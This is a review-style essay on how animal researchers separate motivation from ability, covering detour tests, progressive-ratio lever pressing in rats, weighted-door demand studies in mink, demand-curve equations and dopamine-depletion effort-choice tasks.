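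None of the suspected confounds had a statistically significant effect. At the nest, these were body size, sex, the number of training trials, the number of chicks and how late in the season the eggs were laid. In captivity, they were age, how readily the bird explored a new room, how many worms it had eaten and how long it took to finish its trials. Scores were somewhat consistent, with a repeatability (the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals) of 0.19 from one year to the next and 0.18 between the nest and the cylinder. But only eight birds took the nest test in both years, and only ten took both the nest test and the cylinder test.

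The nest test took away the food reward, but the parents still had a strong reason to get in. The 2021 preprint, *Inhibitory control performance is repeatable across years and contexts*, says that the design "maximised motivation". This is reasonable because if every parent is very eager to reach its chicks, differences in eagerness can't explain much of the difference in scores. However, the test can't show what would happen if the goal mattered less.

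The study shows that a detour score need not depend on hunger, and that a small part of it is consistent for each bird across settings. It doesn't overturn the pheasant result, because Davidson and colleagues didn't measure persistence separately, and scoring only the first action excluded repeated attempts. The two studies mostly agree. Counting every peck mixes persistence with inhibition, so researchers who want to measure inhibition alone need a different score.

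### How reliable are the scores?

Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025) have since reached similar conclusions about the wider field in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review of 143 papers. They found that the cylinder and its variants were the most common test, at about 31% of the total. They conclude that the usual tests often lack validity and reliability, and that it is still unclear whether inhibitory control is one ability or several. In *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* (2026), the elephants did well, but their individual scores again had low, though statistically significant, repeatability.

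Low repeatability makes it difficult to correct persistence for ability. An experimenter might divide each bird's persistence by its inhibitory control to estimate how much the worm mattered to it. But with a repeatability of about 0.2, four-fifths of the variation in the ability score comes from something other than lasting differences between birds, so the correction would add more noise than information. Averaging many trials would reduce the noise, but the birds learn with practice, so later trials would measure something else.

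### Infants who fail and later pass

Human infants go through a stage of failing the same kind of test. The developmental psychologist Adele Diamond gave them a toy in a clear box with one open side. Infants of 6 to 11 months find it very hard not to reach straight for the toy, but they improve steadily between about six months and a year. Infant rhesus monkeys make similar progress between one and four months.

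Psychologists attribute this improvement to growing ability rather than a growing desire for the toy. The failing infant keeps reaching, so it hasn't lost interest. For part of this period, infants also do better with an opaque box than with an otherwise identical clear one, but an infant that didn't care about the toy should do badly with both. If anything, wanting the toy more should strengthen the reach against the clear wall, so a rise in desire would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

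Brain studies support the same conclusion. Diamond links the change to the maturing of the prefrontal cortex, and adult monkeys with damage there have trouble with clear barriers. In an experiment described by Kabadayi and colleagues, marmosets with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did badly at first but overcame the problem after long practice with an opaque box. Marmosets with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex had trouble applying what they had learned with the opaque box to the clear one. The first group seems to have had trouble holding back the reach, and the second seeing that the same solution still applied.

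Repeated testing helps as well as maturation. Infants whom Diamond tested every two weeks succeeded about two to four weeks earlier than a comparison group that was not tested repeatedly. Raven chicks, which master the cylinder at about ten weeks old, benefit similarly from repeated testing.

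## Rats pressing a lever for ever more work per reward

Pecking at a clear tube takes too little effort to show how much a pheasant values a worm. To find that out, experimenters can drop the puzzle and increase the work required for the food. With rats, that work is usually a number of presses on a lever they already know how to use.

Hodos (1961), in *Progressive ratio as a measure of reward strength*, trained four rats on a progressive-ratio schedule, in which each reward takes more presses than the last. In this experiment, the number of presses rose by a fixed amount each time. The breakpoint is the largest work requirement an animal completes for one reward before it stops responding. The rats' breakpoints depended on the reward, which Hodos varied in concentration and volume, and on how deprived they were.

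Many laboratories now use a steeper sequence, in which successive rewards take 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20, 25, 32 and 40 presses, and so on. The requirement for the nth reward is 5e^(0.2n) − 5, rounded to a whole number. The seventeenth reward, still a single sip or pellet, takes 145 presses, which brings the rat's total to 713.

Under the model of when to stop, if the reward is sure to come after N presses and each press takes effort c, the rat should stop once Nc exceeds the reward's value V, so the breakpoint is roughly V/c. As with the number of failed attempts, either a heavier lever or a less appealing reward could lower the breakpoint by the same amount. The rat's expectation of success may also matter, because the rat doesn't know how many presses are currently required. After 150 presses without food, it can't be sure whether more presses are needed or the lever has stopped working.

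### What else moves the breakpoint

In 1963 Hodos and a colleague varied both the step size and the reward volume, again with four rats. Rats given bigger drinks completed larger ratios when the requirement rose in large steps, but did worse when it rose in small steps, because they filled up along the way. If the requirement starts at 2 and rises by 2, a rat reaches 40 presses at its twentieth drink, but if it starts at 20 and rises by 20, the rat reaches 40 at its second. A breakpoint of 40 can therefore come from a rat that is nearly full or from one that is still thirsty.

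The experimenter also has to decide when a rat has stopped pressing. Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule*, waited for five minutes without a press. In *Long-Term Effects of Chronic Intermittent Ethanol Exposure in Adolescent and Adult Rats*, the session ended after an hour without a reward, and other researchers have used 20 minutes. This choice can change the result. In *A Longitudinal Operant Assessment of Cognitive and Behavioural Changes in the HdhQ111*, mice reached higher ratios when the "break point", which there seems to mean the time limit, was higher.

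A limit on time without a reward also penalises slow animals. A rat that presses once every ten seconds makes 120 presses in 20 minutes, so under a 20-minute limit it would count as having given up on any ratio above 120, even if it never paused.

Motor ability can matter in other ways. An earlier study by Skjoldager, Pierre and Mittleman found that rats on a progressive ratio paused longer and pressed more slowly when the lever was higher and stiffer. Training probably matters too, because a rat that has often earned food after long runs of presses has more reason to expect it after the next one. Laboratories also differ in how they train their rats. Olarte-Sánchez's rats had worked for at most five presses per reward before the progressive ratio began, while the rats in the ethanol study had worked for ten.

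### Separating the reward's pull from the speed of the paw

One way to correct for ability is to use the whole record of presses and pauses instead of only the point where the rat stops. Bradshaw and Killeen proposed a model of this kind in 2012. It has two main equations:

pause = T₀ + kT

running rate = 1 / [δ(1 + T/a)].

T is the time the previous ratio took, from one reward to the next. The pause is the time between getting a reward and starting to press again, and the running rate is the speed of pressing after the pause. The overall rate is the number of presses in the ratio divided by its total time, including the pause.

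The model has four parameters, which researchers estimate separately for each rat:

- δ is the shortest time in which the rat can make a press. It stands for motor capacity, and 1/δ is the rat's top speed.
- a, or "specific activation", is how long a single reward keeps the rat active, in seconds. It stands for the reward's incentive value. When the last ratio took exactly a seconds, the rat runs at half its top speed.
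- T₀ is the shortest pause after a reward.
- k sets how much the pause grows as rewards come further apart.

A long ratio delays the next reward, and this delay makes the rat pause longer and press more slowly on the following ratio, which is longer still. In the model, the rat just keeps slowing down until the experimenter's time limit runs out, without ever weighing the reward against the work and deciding to stop.

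The equations also imply a limit on how much work a rat can sustain. With the ratio fixed at N, the time per reward settles at a steady value only if N is below a(1 − k)/δ. Above that limit, each reward takes longer than the one before. The limit is higher if the reward is more activating or if the rat can press faster, so it combines incentive value with motor capacity, much as V/c combines value with cost.

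### How well the parameters separate

Olarte-Sánchez, Bradshaw and colleagues tested the model on 24 rats. Half worked for a sugar solution and half for corn oil, in daily 40-minute sessions. The researchers first kept the rats at 80% of their normal weight, then gave them free access to food in their home cages.

When the rats had free access to food, the parameter a fell for both rewards, and so did the breakpoint, while δ did not change measurably. This is expected if a reflects how much the rat wants the food and δ reflects how fast it can press. But the shortest pause also became shorter, and k rose, so pauses grew faster as rewards came further apart. Hunger therefore changed three of the four parameters, and no single number captured its effect.

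The comparison between rewards seems to show that a can pick up a difference the breakpoint misses. In Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues' hungry rats, after injections that contained no drug, the averages were:

| Reward | a (seconds) | δ (seconds) | T₀ (seconds) | k | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar solution | 23.4 | 0.21 | 3.33 | 0.51 | 163 |
| Corn oil | 70.2 | 0.44 | 5.63 | 0.63 | 174 |

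The value of *a* was three times as high for corn oil, but the breakpoints were about the same. An earlier study by the same group had found higher breakpoints for corn oil using the same two rewards, and the researchers couldn't explain why the results of the two studies differed.

The model offers one possible explanation, since putting the average values into its equations gives a rough forecast of a session. A rat working for sugar finishes the 145-press ratio after about 23 minutes and needs almost 20 more for the next one, which takes 178 presses, but the session ends before then. A rat working for corn oil finishes the 145-press ratio after about 37 minutes and also runs out of time, so both would get a breakpoint of 145. Averages hide large differences between rats, but the calculation suggests that session length strongly influenced these breakpoints. The rats on corn oil had a higher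 a, but they also paused longer and had a higher δ.

There is also reason to doubt that corn oil was worth three times as much to the rats as sugar. In the model, the average time per press during a run is δ + (δ/a)T, a straight line that starts at δ and rises by δ/a for every extra second (T) the previous ratio took. Researchers in effect calculate a by dividing δ by the slope. The slope is only about 30% lower for corn oil than for sugar, so most of the threefold gap in a comes from the higher δ. The difference in δ wasn't statistically significant, and corn oil seems unlikely to change a rat's top speed by that much. If something else inflated δ, such as rats breaking off to groom the oil from their faces, it would also have inflated a. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that grooming may explain the longer pauses after corn oil.

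The clearest separation between the parameters came when the team gave the rats THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, which is known to increase eating. In the sugar group, the parameter a rose from about 23 seconds to 31 at the middle dose and 30 at the highest, while the other parameters and the breakpoint did not change measurably. THC had no measurable effect on any parameter for corn oil, or for food pellets in a reanalysis of older data. The sugar result needs repeating because it only just passed the usual statistical threshold and was one of a dozen such tests. If it is real, THC may have made the sugar taste sweeter, because taste buds have receptors for it. The rise in a would then reflect the quality of the reward, as intended.

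Other experiments fit the intended meanings of a and δ. a rises with the volume of a sugar drink, and sedating drugs such as clozapine increase δ. In pigeons, with an earlier version of the model, bigger rewards mainly affected a, while replacing the pecking key with a treadle mainly affected δ.

### Presses that come in bouts

Rats often press a lever in quick bursts with long gaps between them. Brackney, Cheung and colleagues (2011) based a different approach on this pattern in *The Isolation of Motivational, Motoric, and Schedule Effects on Operant Performance*. They trained six rats on a lever that delivered a pellet for the first press after an unpredictable wait, two minutes on average. Unlike a progressive ratio, this schedule keeps the rate of reward nearly constant when the rat presses faster or slower.

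Their model treats the rat as either engaged with the lever or busy with something else. After each press, it leaves the lever with probability q. While it is engaged, it presses at a rate w, and while it is away, it comes back at a rate b. No gap between presses can be shorter than δ. For any longer gap τ, the probability density is

(1 − q)we^(−w(τ − δ)) + qbe^(−b(τ − δ)).

The first term describes the short gaps within bouts, and the second describes the long gaps between bouts. An ordinary count of presses per minute combines both kinds of gap.

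The experimenters then changed one thing at a time. A day without food increased only b, so hungry rats came back to the lever sooner but pressed no faster once there. When the rats had to make five presses at the end of each wait instead of one, they pressed in longer and faster bouts, but started them less often.

The heavy lever was 16.5 centimetres above the floor and took about sixteen times as much force to press as the light one. Rats pressed both at about the same overall rate, so counting presses alone would have missed the effect of the extra effort. Fitting the model showed that each press on the heavy lever took about 0.03 seconds longer and that the rats started fewer bouts. They also seemed to press faster within bouts, which would explain why the overall rate hardly changed, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

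Brackney and colleagues conclude that a change in b alone points to motivation, while a change in δ points to motor ability. This helps sort the effects of a drug, but b rises when the rat is hungry and falls when the lever is heavy. Like the breakpoint, it reflects both the value of the food and the effort of pressing the lever, so it isn't a measure of how much the rat wants food. The hunger test was also a single session with six rats.

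The most direct evidence about giving up came when the researchers stopped delivering pellets. Over the session, the gaps between bouts of pressing grew from about 10 seconds to about 100, but within bouts the rats still pressed about every 0.3 seconds. The rats gave up by returning to the lever less and less often, so a rule that ended the session after one or two minutes without a press could easily have cut off a rat that was about to return.

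Hunger acts in different places in the two models, perhaps because the schedules differ. The progressive-ratio model has no term for bouts, so Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues reason that any effect of bouts would show up in δ. Since hunger didn't change δ, they suspect that rats on a progressive ratio may not press in bouts at all. This evidence is indirect, and analyzing the gaps between presses would settle the question.

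### What a measures

As a measure of motivation, *a* is better controlled than the breakpoint. It doesn't depend on when the experimenter decides that a rat has stopped, it uses every completed ratio after the first, and it accounts for how fast the rat can press. But the evidence doesn't support treating it as a measure of goal strength.

The first principle of the theory behind it is that incentives and reinforcers increase an organism's activity, and the second is that competing responses limit that activity (*Theory of reinforcement schedules*, 2023). Neither principle requires the rat to press for the sake of the food. A rat pressing from habit, in Dickinson's sense, would still yield a value of *a*. The drop in *a* when Olarte-Sánchez's rats could eat freely doesn't rule out habit either, because the estimates came from ten sessions, which gave the rats time to learn that the reward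 was now less exciting.

Drugs that block dopamine lower the model's parameter *a*, and the model's users have taken this to mean that the food has become less rewarding. But rats with depleted dopamine still eat freely available food, even though they do less work to get food, which suggests that *a* may partly reflect willingness to work.

The unit of *a* is also a problem. A value of 30 seconds means that the reward keeps the rat active for that long in this box, on this schedule. It doesn't show how the rat would choose between the food and warmth, safety or company. To establish that *a* measures how much a goal matters, researchers would need to show that it predicts such choices and doesn't change when the lever is made heavier.

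### Letting the rat lower the price

In an ordinary progressive-ratio session, a rat can only keep pressing or stop. In *A Progressive Ratio Task with Costly Resets Reveals Adaptive Effort-Delay Trade-Offs*, Rivera, Guerrero Leon and colleagues (2025) raised the requirement by one press after each pellet but gave rats a second lever that reset it to one press. Using the second lever made both levers disappear for 10 seconds in some sessions and 60 seconds in others. The rats got no signal for which delay applied, so they had to try the second lever to find out.

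The rats used the reset sensibly, working through more ratios before resetting when it meant a 60-second delay than when it meant a 10-second one. They earned an average of 328 pellets per session with the 10-second delay and 210 with the 60-second delay, compared with 67 on the ordinary schedule. In an earlier experiment where resetting carried no penalty, rats usually reset after one or a few rewards.

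The task has a best answer that depends on the rat's speed. Suppose a rat presses p times per second, takes h seconds to collect and eat each pellet, and resets after n pellets, at a cost of D seconds. The n ratios add up to n(n + 1)/2 presses, so its rate of earning is

n / [D + nh + n(n + 1)/(2p)].

Dividing top and bottom by n shows that the rat does best when D/n + n/(2p) is as small as possible, which happens at n = √(2pD), rounded to a nearby whole number. The eating time h doesn't affect the best n because it is the same for every pellet. At one press per second, the best bout is four or five pellets with the short delay and eleven with the long one. Rivera and colleagues give six and fifteen for that speed, but their formula yields those figures at about two presses per second.

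They calculated a separate optimum for each session from the rat's own pressing rate. Across 87 sessions, the number of pellets the rats earned before resetting correlated strongly with the optimum (0.81). But the rats nearly always worked too long, and the typical bout was at or below the optimum in only two sessions. If the error in the example also affected the session optima, the true optima would be lower and the rats would have overshot by more. The optima would also be lower if they accounted for the effort of pressing as well as the time.

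The loss from working too long is often modest. With the short delay, a rat that presses once a second and takes two seconds to eat a pellet gets about 8.6 pellets per minute if it resets after four, and 7.1 if it resets after ten. Resetting after ten would make the rat look more than twice as persistent, even though it gets less food. Animals and people face a similar problem when deciding when to leave a patch of dwindling food, and they often stay too long.

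Rats with higher breakpoints on the ordinary schedule also worked longer before resetting, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.77 for the short and long delays. Rivera and colleagues take this as evidence that each rat has a stable sensitivity to effort. Pressing speed may explain some of the correlation, since fast pressers complete larger ratios in the same time and have longer optimal bouts.

Using each rat's own speed makes the comparison fairer to slow rats, which should reset sooner however much they like the pellets. But speed also reflects motivation. When Olarte-Sánchez's rats weren't hungry, they slowed down more steeply as the ratio grew. If hunger makes a rat press faster, the formula gives that rat a higher optimum and counts part of the effect of hunger as ability. The formula also leaves out the value of a pellet, so two rats with the same speed should reset at the same point even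 if one cares much more about the pellets.

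## Caged mink pushing weighted doors to reach water

A strong rat may press a lever more often than a weak one for the same pellet. But if one rat works harder for pellets than for something else, its strength can't explain the difference. Comparing how hard the same animal works for several goods therefore removes much of the effect of ability. Animal welfare researchers adopted this kind of comparison to find out what caged animals most lack.

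In 1983 the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins proposed using a method from economics to identify what animals need. People keep buying bread when its price rises, but they cut back on luxuries. She tried the idea on battery hens, which have no litter to scratch and dustbathe in. In one experiment, hens chose between food and litter after different periods without food. In another, she varied how much time they had available, a hen's nearest equivalent of income. Neither experiment gave evidence that hens treat litter as a necessity, though she regarded the results as preliminary.

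Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, argued that how hard an animal will work to reach or escape a situation indicates how it feels about that situation. If an animal keeps working for something even as it takes more effort to get, she wrote, withholding it is very likely to cause suffering.

### Seven compartments

The best-known test of this kind is by Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*. They housed eight male and eight female American mink separately, each in an ordinary farm cage that opened onto seven compartments. One held a pool 1.5 metres long, filled with 20 centimetres of water. Five others held a platform at the top of a two-metre vertical tunnel, a box of hay to nest in, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, and objects that changed every day, such as a traffic cone. The seventh was empty, to measure how much the mink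 wanted extra space alone. Food was freely available in the home cage.

To enter a compartment, a mink had to push through a one-way door weighted with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 kilograms. Each weight stayed on for seven days. The mink lived in the apparatus throughout, so they couldn't skip a costly swim and wait for a free one later. The experimenters recorded visits around the clock and calculated four measures of value:

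- Elasticity of demand is how steeply consumption of something falls as its price rises. They took it from the slope of a plot of the logarithm of visits against the logarithm of door weight.
- Reservation price is the highest price the animal pays. It resembles the breakpoint in experiments with levers.
- Total expenditure is the price of each visit added up over all visits.
- Consumer surplus is the area under the demand curve, which plots consumption against price. It is meant to capture how much the animal would have paid for all its visits, beyond what it did pay.

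The pool came first on all four measures, though its lead was not enormous. Milius reports in *Consumer survey* that the mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach the hay, which came second.

The researchers then blocked access to one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by 50% when the mink had no food and by 34% when they couldn't reach the pool, but it did not rise when they couldn't reach the hay or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues call the responses to losing food and losing the pool indistinguishable, but their manuscript gives a test statistic for the difference (t = 2.47) that would normally be significant with 14 animals, so either the number or the conclusion is probably a mistake. Mink that became more active without the pool also tended to show larger rises in cortisol,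 so exertion may explain some of the rise.

### Two mink with the same highest price

The four measures needn't agree. Suppose two mink can visit a pool at four different prices, for one day each:

| Door weight (kg) | Mink A: visits | Mink A: total weight pushed (kg) | Mink B: visits | Mink B: total weight pushed (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
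| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B both have a reservation price of 2 kg. Each time the door's weight goes up fourfold, A makes a quarter as many visits and B makes half as many. The elasticity is log 4/log 4 = 1 for A and log 2/log 4 = 0.5 for B. This calculation leaves out the last row because zero has no logarithm. Economists call demand inelastic when elasticity is below 1, and some welfare researchers have used that as the line between a necessity and a luxury. By this standard, the pool matters more to B.

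Expenditure and consumer surplus give the opposite ranking. A pushes 12 kg in total and B only 7 kg, and the area under A's demand curve is about twice as large as B's. The measures disagree only because of the visits made when the door is light. A visits the pool very often then and drops most of those visits as the door gets heavier, but the two mink behave identically with the 2 kg door.

Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, argue that price elasticity is the worse guide in such cases. It leaves out how hard the animal must work to keep its consumption up, which for B is very little. It also tends not to distinguish defending a preferred level of consumption from getting full quickly. They prefer consumer surplus, though they add that neither measure accounts for the effects of income. However, consumer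 surplus can overrate something an animal uses a lot when it is free and underrate something it needs only briefly.

The choice of measure made less difference in the mink experiments than in the table. In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough report good agreement among reservation price, consumer surplus, price elasticity and income elasticity. But they found that the baseline cost of a resource influenced its elasticity.

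This could happen with the platform at the top of the tunnel. Suppose the climb takes as much effort as pushing half a kilogram, and a mink halves its visits whenever the total effort doubles. When the door weight goes from 0.5 to 1 kg, the total effort goes from the equivalent of 1 kg to 1.5 kg, so visits fall by a third. An experimenter who counts only the door weight, which has doubled, would calculate an elasticity of just under 0.6. Without the climb, the same mink would halve its visits and the elasticity would be 1. The climb would therefore make the platform look more like a necessity.

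### Longer visits and hidden rewards

A mink can also respond to a heavy door by going in less often and staying longer. Eight visits of three minutes and four visits of six minutes give the same total time in the pool, but counting visits would make consumption appear to have halved. The mink did respond this way for the pool, the hay and the changing objects, and the total time they spent in each of these compartments did not fall as the doors got heavier. Cooper and Mason, in *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals*, add that animals use a resource more intensely after working harder to reach it, so even the time spent inside can understate how much they consume.

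An experimenter could fix the length of each visit, but that changes what the mink gets from it. A mink can eat a small meal in two minutes but can hardly sleep in that time. Cooper and Mason recommend the reservation price because changes in the number and length of visits affect it less, though they still affect it somewhat. A mink that has stayed away from the pool for several days may want the next swim more, and a mink will push a heavier door for a longer swim.

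A mink's motivation can also depend on whether it can see or smell the resource. Warburton and Mason (2003), in *Is out of sight out of mind?*, tested six mink in two arrangements. In one, cues from the resource were present where the mink chose, and in the other the resource was distant and screened. The mink could work for food, a bath, a toy or unpredictable social contact. The cues affected baseline visits, elasticity and consumer surplus for some resources but not others. Expenditure showed a similar trend that wasn't statistically significant, and the highest price showed no effect. Food ranked first in both arrangements, but the mink were less motivated to reach the toy when they couldn't detect it from the door.

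Warburton and Mason point out that seeing a resource could make an animal want it more, as the worm behind clear plastic seemed to do for pheasants, or could tell the animal what it wanted to know and make a visit unnecessary. The result favours reservation price, but with only six mink the experiment could easily have missed an effect of cues on it.

### How much a mink can push

Reservation price is limited by the weight the animal can push. In the first experiment, it was also limited to 1.25 kg, the weight of the heaviest door. Most of the mink opened that door for several resources, so this measure couldn't reliably distinguish the value of the pool from that of the hay, the platform or the changing objects.

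The team therefore tested another 16 mink with doors of up to 3 kg, well above the body weight of an average male. They also put the food behind a door of its own, as a yardstick. The average highest prices were:

| Resource | Highest price paid (kg) |
|---|---|
| Food | 2.06 |
| Bath | 2.00 |
| Sight of neighbouring mink | 1.69 |
| Changing objects | 1.63 |
| Bowl of water | 1.59 |
| Tunnel | 1.31 |
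| Toys | 1.28 |

Some mink could open heavier doors than others, but there was no evidence that they ranked the resources differently. The advantage of comparing resources within one animal is that a weak mink should push less weight for all of them but still rank them in the same order. The difference between the weights pushed for the bath and for the bowl also suggests that the mink weren't pushing only for a drink.

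The finding that mink pushed nearly as much weight for the bath as for food is harder to interpret. A mink with no other source of food has good reason to open the heaviest door it can, so the most it will push for food may be close to the limit of its strength. If so, the result shows that mink push almost as hard as they can for a swim. It doesn't show that swimming matters to them as much as eating, because the test can't distinguish between two goals that both bring out the animal's full effort, even if one matters much more to it.

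### Mink that stay dry

Studies of mink using other methods have given less consistent results. Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *To swim or not to swim*, reviewed the evidence and found large differences between individuals. In one study, 14 of 40 mink with free access to a bath never entered it. In another, the number of swims in 24 hours ranged from 0 to 177 across 11 mink. Two studies found that mink spent only about 1.4% of observations in or around the bath. As Vinke and colleagues acknowledge, swimming may still be important, because an animal may need to do something only briefly.

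Water can also be an obstacle. When mink had to cross a bath to get to the food or the nest box, they reached the food more slowly and crossed less often than when they could stay dry. They also scratched at the blocked entrance to a dry tunnel. In other experiments, mink pressed a lever for either a bath or a running wheel, and demand for the two was about equally elastic. The mink used the wheel more, and requiring more presses for one did not make them use the other more, so the wheel wasn't simply a replacement for the bath.

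The evidence on stress is mixed as well. Another group also found that stress hormones rose after the bath was blocked, but a later study by Warburton and Mason found no significant rise, although the mink did scrabble to get in. Vinke and colleagues suggest that a suddenly blocked door may be frustrating whatever is behind it. The first mink study gives some reason to doubt this, because blocking the hay and the empty compartment did not raise stress hormones. Vinke and colleagues also suggest that mink used to drinking from the bath may drink less without it, which could raise cortisol.

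They conclude that swimming is probably an incentive that creates its own motivation rather than an innate need. Mink that had never had a bath did not consistently show more repetitive, abnormal behaviour than mink that had one. The European Fur Breeders' Association and the International Fur Trade Federation helped to fund the work, but one of its authors, Jonathan Cooper, had also worked on the original mink study.

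The door experiments may measure a goal that the apparatus helped to create. A mink has to discover the pool before anyone can measure how much weight it will push to reach it, and that weight may be poor evidence of how much a farmed mink that has never seen a pool wants one. This doesn't make the goal weaker in the mink that have it. People also work hard for things they wouldn't have missed if they had never encountered them.

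Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017), in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, agree that demand experiments consistently find a high value for swimming water, while other studies indicate the opposite. They argue that the choice between the methods depends partly on values, and that the lack of swimming water is a welfare problem. According to the campaign group Humane World for Animals, the European Food Safety Authority's 2025 opinion, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, also includes the lack of swimming water among the main problems on fur farms.

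### Putting different goods on one scale

Visits to a pool, pellets and doses of a drug come in different units, so their demand curves are hard to compare. In 2008 the psychologists Steven Hursh and Alan Silberberg proposed an equation meant to solve this:

log Q = log Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1).

Q is the amount consumed at price C, and Q₀ is the amount consumed at a price of zero. k sets the range of the curve in powers of ten, and α sets how fast consumption declines. The bracket is zero when the price is zero and approaches −1 as the price rises, so consumption falls from Q₀ towards Q₀/10^k. This curve lets elasticity change with price, unlike the straight line fitted to the mink's visits.

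The equation multiplies the price, C, by Q₀. The product Q₀C is the number of presses the animal would have to make to go on consuming as much as it does for free. Suppose a rat eats 100 pellets when they are free. If an experimenter cuts every pellet in half, the rat should want 200 halves, and a price of 10 presses per half is equivalent to 20 per whole pellet. Q₀C is 2,000 in both cases, so α should stay the same whatever the size of the unit.

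A smaller α means that the animal defends its consumption more strongly. Researchers turn it into an "essential value", which *Individual corticosterone response to intermittent swim stress*, a study of rats working for alcohol, gives as

EV = 1/(100αk^1.5).

With k = 2 and α = 0.0001, the essential value is about 35 for both whole and half pellets. The rat's total work peaks at about 29 presses per whole pellet, or half that per half pellet. Multiplying each number by its Q₀ gives about 2,900 presses in both cases. For a given k, essential value is proportional to this product, so it in effect measures how many presses a full supply would take at the point where the animal works hardest.

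The same adjustment would help with mink A and B. A visits more when the door is light, so it would have to do more work to keep its visits up as the door gets heavier. The adjustment would remove some of the penalty A receives for those easy visits when elasticity is the measure.

Animals don't always follow the equation. When hens pecked a key for timed access to food, the food had a higher essential value if each period of access was shorter, although the scaling should have made the length irrelevant. A hen can eat faster when it has less time, so halving the period may not halve the food it gets. *Essential value of cocaine and food in rats* describes an experiment in which the model systematically underestimated how much cocaine the rats consumed, and a second that tested whether weight loss was the reason.

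The equation also cannot represent an animal that quits. It predicts that consumption never falls below Q₀/10^k, so with k = 2, a rat that eats 100 free pellets would still earn one however much work each pellet took. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers must also drop or alter the observations where an animal has stopped. In 2015 Koffarnus and colleagues introduced a version that accepts zeros in the data. Gilroy (2022) replied that the two versions have the same upper and lower limits and that neither can describe demand at zero.

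An animal may also score zero, or reach only a low breakpoint, because it is slow. In *Dynamic overrepresentation of accumbal cues in food- and opioid-seeking rats*, the rats had only ten minutes at each press requirement, starting at 180 presses per pellet, so a slow but steady rat could earn nothing at first.

Researchers have also disagreed about what to call the results. Gilroy, Kaplan and Reed note in *Interpretation(s) of elasticity in operant demand* that "elasticity" has been used interchangeably with α, essential value and the price at which work peaks. Many researchers don't calculate any of these. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities*, a review covering 2017 to 2025, found that most studies still judged demand curves by eye.

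Institutes for Behavior Resources, which promotes the model, says that Hursh and a colleague published a general version in 2023 that connects demand with the way animals and people discount delayed or uncertain rewards. That version addresses expected success, which the original equation leaves out. But the number of presses still doesn't measure effort. If a stiffer lever doubled the effort of each press and the rat responded only to effort, α would double and the essential value of the same food would fall from 35 to about 18.

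## Rats with depleted dopamine choosing between effort and easy food

Interfering with a rat's dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, can change the rat's behaviour in much the same way as making its food lever harder to press. For decades many neuroscientists thought that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, made food rewarding. If so, a rat without that dopamine should lose interest in food. The psychologist John Salamone and his group tested this by giving rats two ways to eat, one of which took more work.

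### Pellets for work, chow for nothing

In one task, a hungry rat can press a lever five times for a pellet it likes or eat ordinary laboratory chow lying in the chamber. Healthy rats get most of their food by pressing and eat little chow. Experimenters then interfere with dopamine, either by giving a drug such as haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, or by injecting the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine into the accumbens, where it destroys the nerve endings that release dopamine. In a 1991 study, 0.1 milligrams of haloperidol per kilogram of body weight made rats press far less and eat more chow, as did the toxin.

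The other task uses a T-shaped maze. One arm holds four pellets behind a 44-centimetre barrier, and the other holds two pellets with no barrier. Salamone (1998), in *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine and the Rate of Operant Lever Pressing*, reports that rats with depleted dopamine switched from the first arm to the second. A person watching only the lever or the barrier would conclude that these rats no longer cared much about food.

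The controls are evidence against that conclusion. When both foods were free, rats on low doses of these drugs ate as much as before and still preferred the pellets. Rats that had already eaten pressed less, as the drugged rats did, but they also ate less chow. Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018) report in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* that several kinds of appetite suppressant reduced pressing without increasing chow intake. In the maze, depleted rats chose the four pellets when there was no barrier.

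Other controls tested whether the animals were still able to make the effort. When the experimenters took the chow away, depleted rats pressed for pellets nearly as much as healthy ones, although the most severely depleted pressed slightly less. When the open arm of the maze was empty, depleted rats climbed the barrier. In a related experiment with mice, haloperidol had no effect on choice when both arms had a barrier.

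So the rats could climb and still wanted food, but the controls for ability don't rule out that climbing had become harder. Someone with a sore ankle will take the stairs only if there is no lift. *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* describes signs of a mild general problem in the maze experiments. Depletion made rats slower to start in all three conditions, and when the open arm was empty, it slightly and temporarily weakened their preference for the barrier arm.

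The switch to chow is also less consistent than the standard account suggests. In *Comparison of acute treatment with delayed-onset versus rapid-acting antidepressants on effort-related choice*, tetrabenazine, which depletes dopamine, reduced pressing and increased chow intake as expected. Haloperidol reduced pressing but left chow intake unchanged, which looks less like switching to another source of food. Dopamine is also not the only system involved. In *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats*, every group chose the high-effort option on more than 75% of trials before surgery. At first after surgery, groups with damage to the frontal cortex or the dopamine system on one side of the brain chose it on fewer than 20% of trials, compared with over half for rats given a sham operation.

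### The deficit grows with the number of presses

If dopamine loss makes rats weigh effort more heavily, it should affect them most when food takes a lot of work. Salamone's group tested rats that had to make 1, 4, 16 or 64 presses per pellet. Depletion had no effect when one press was enough, and its effect grew with the requirement. Feeding rats beforehand cut pressing by about 50–60% at every requirement. Low doses of haloperidol and tetrabenazine also made demand for food more elastic, meaning rats cut back faster as the number of presses rose.

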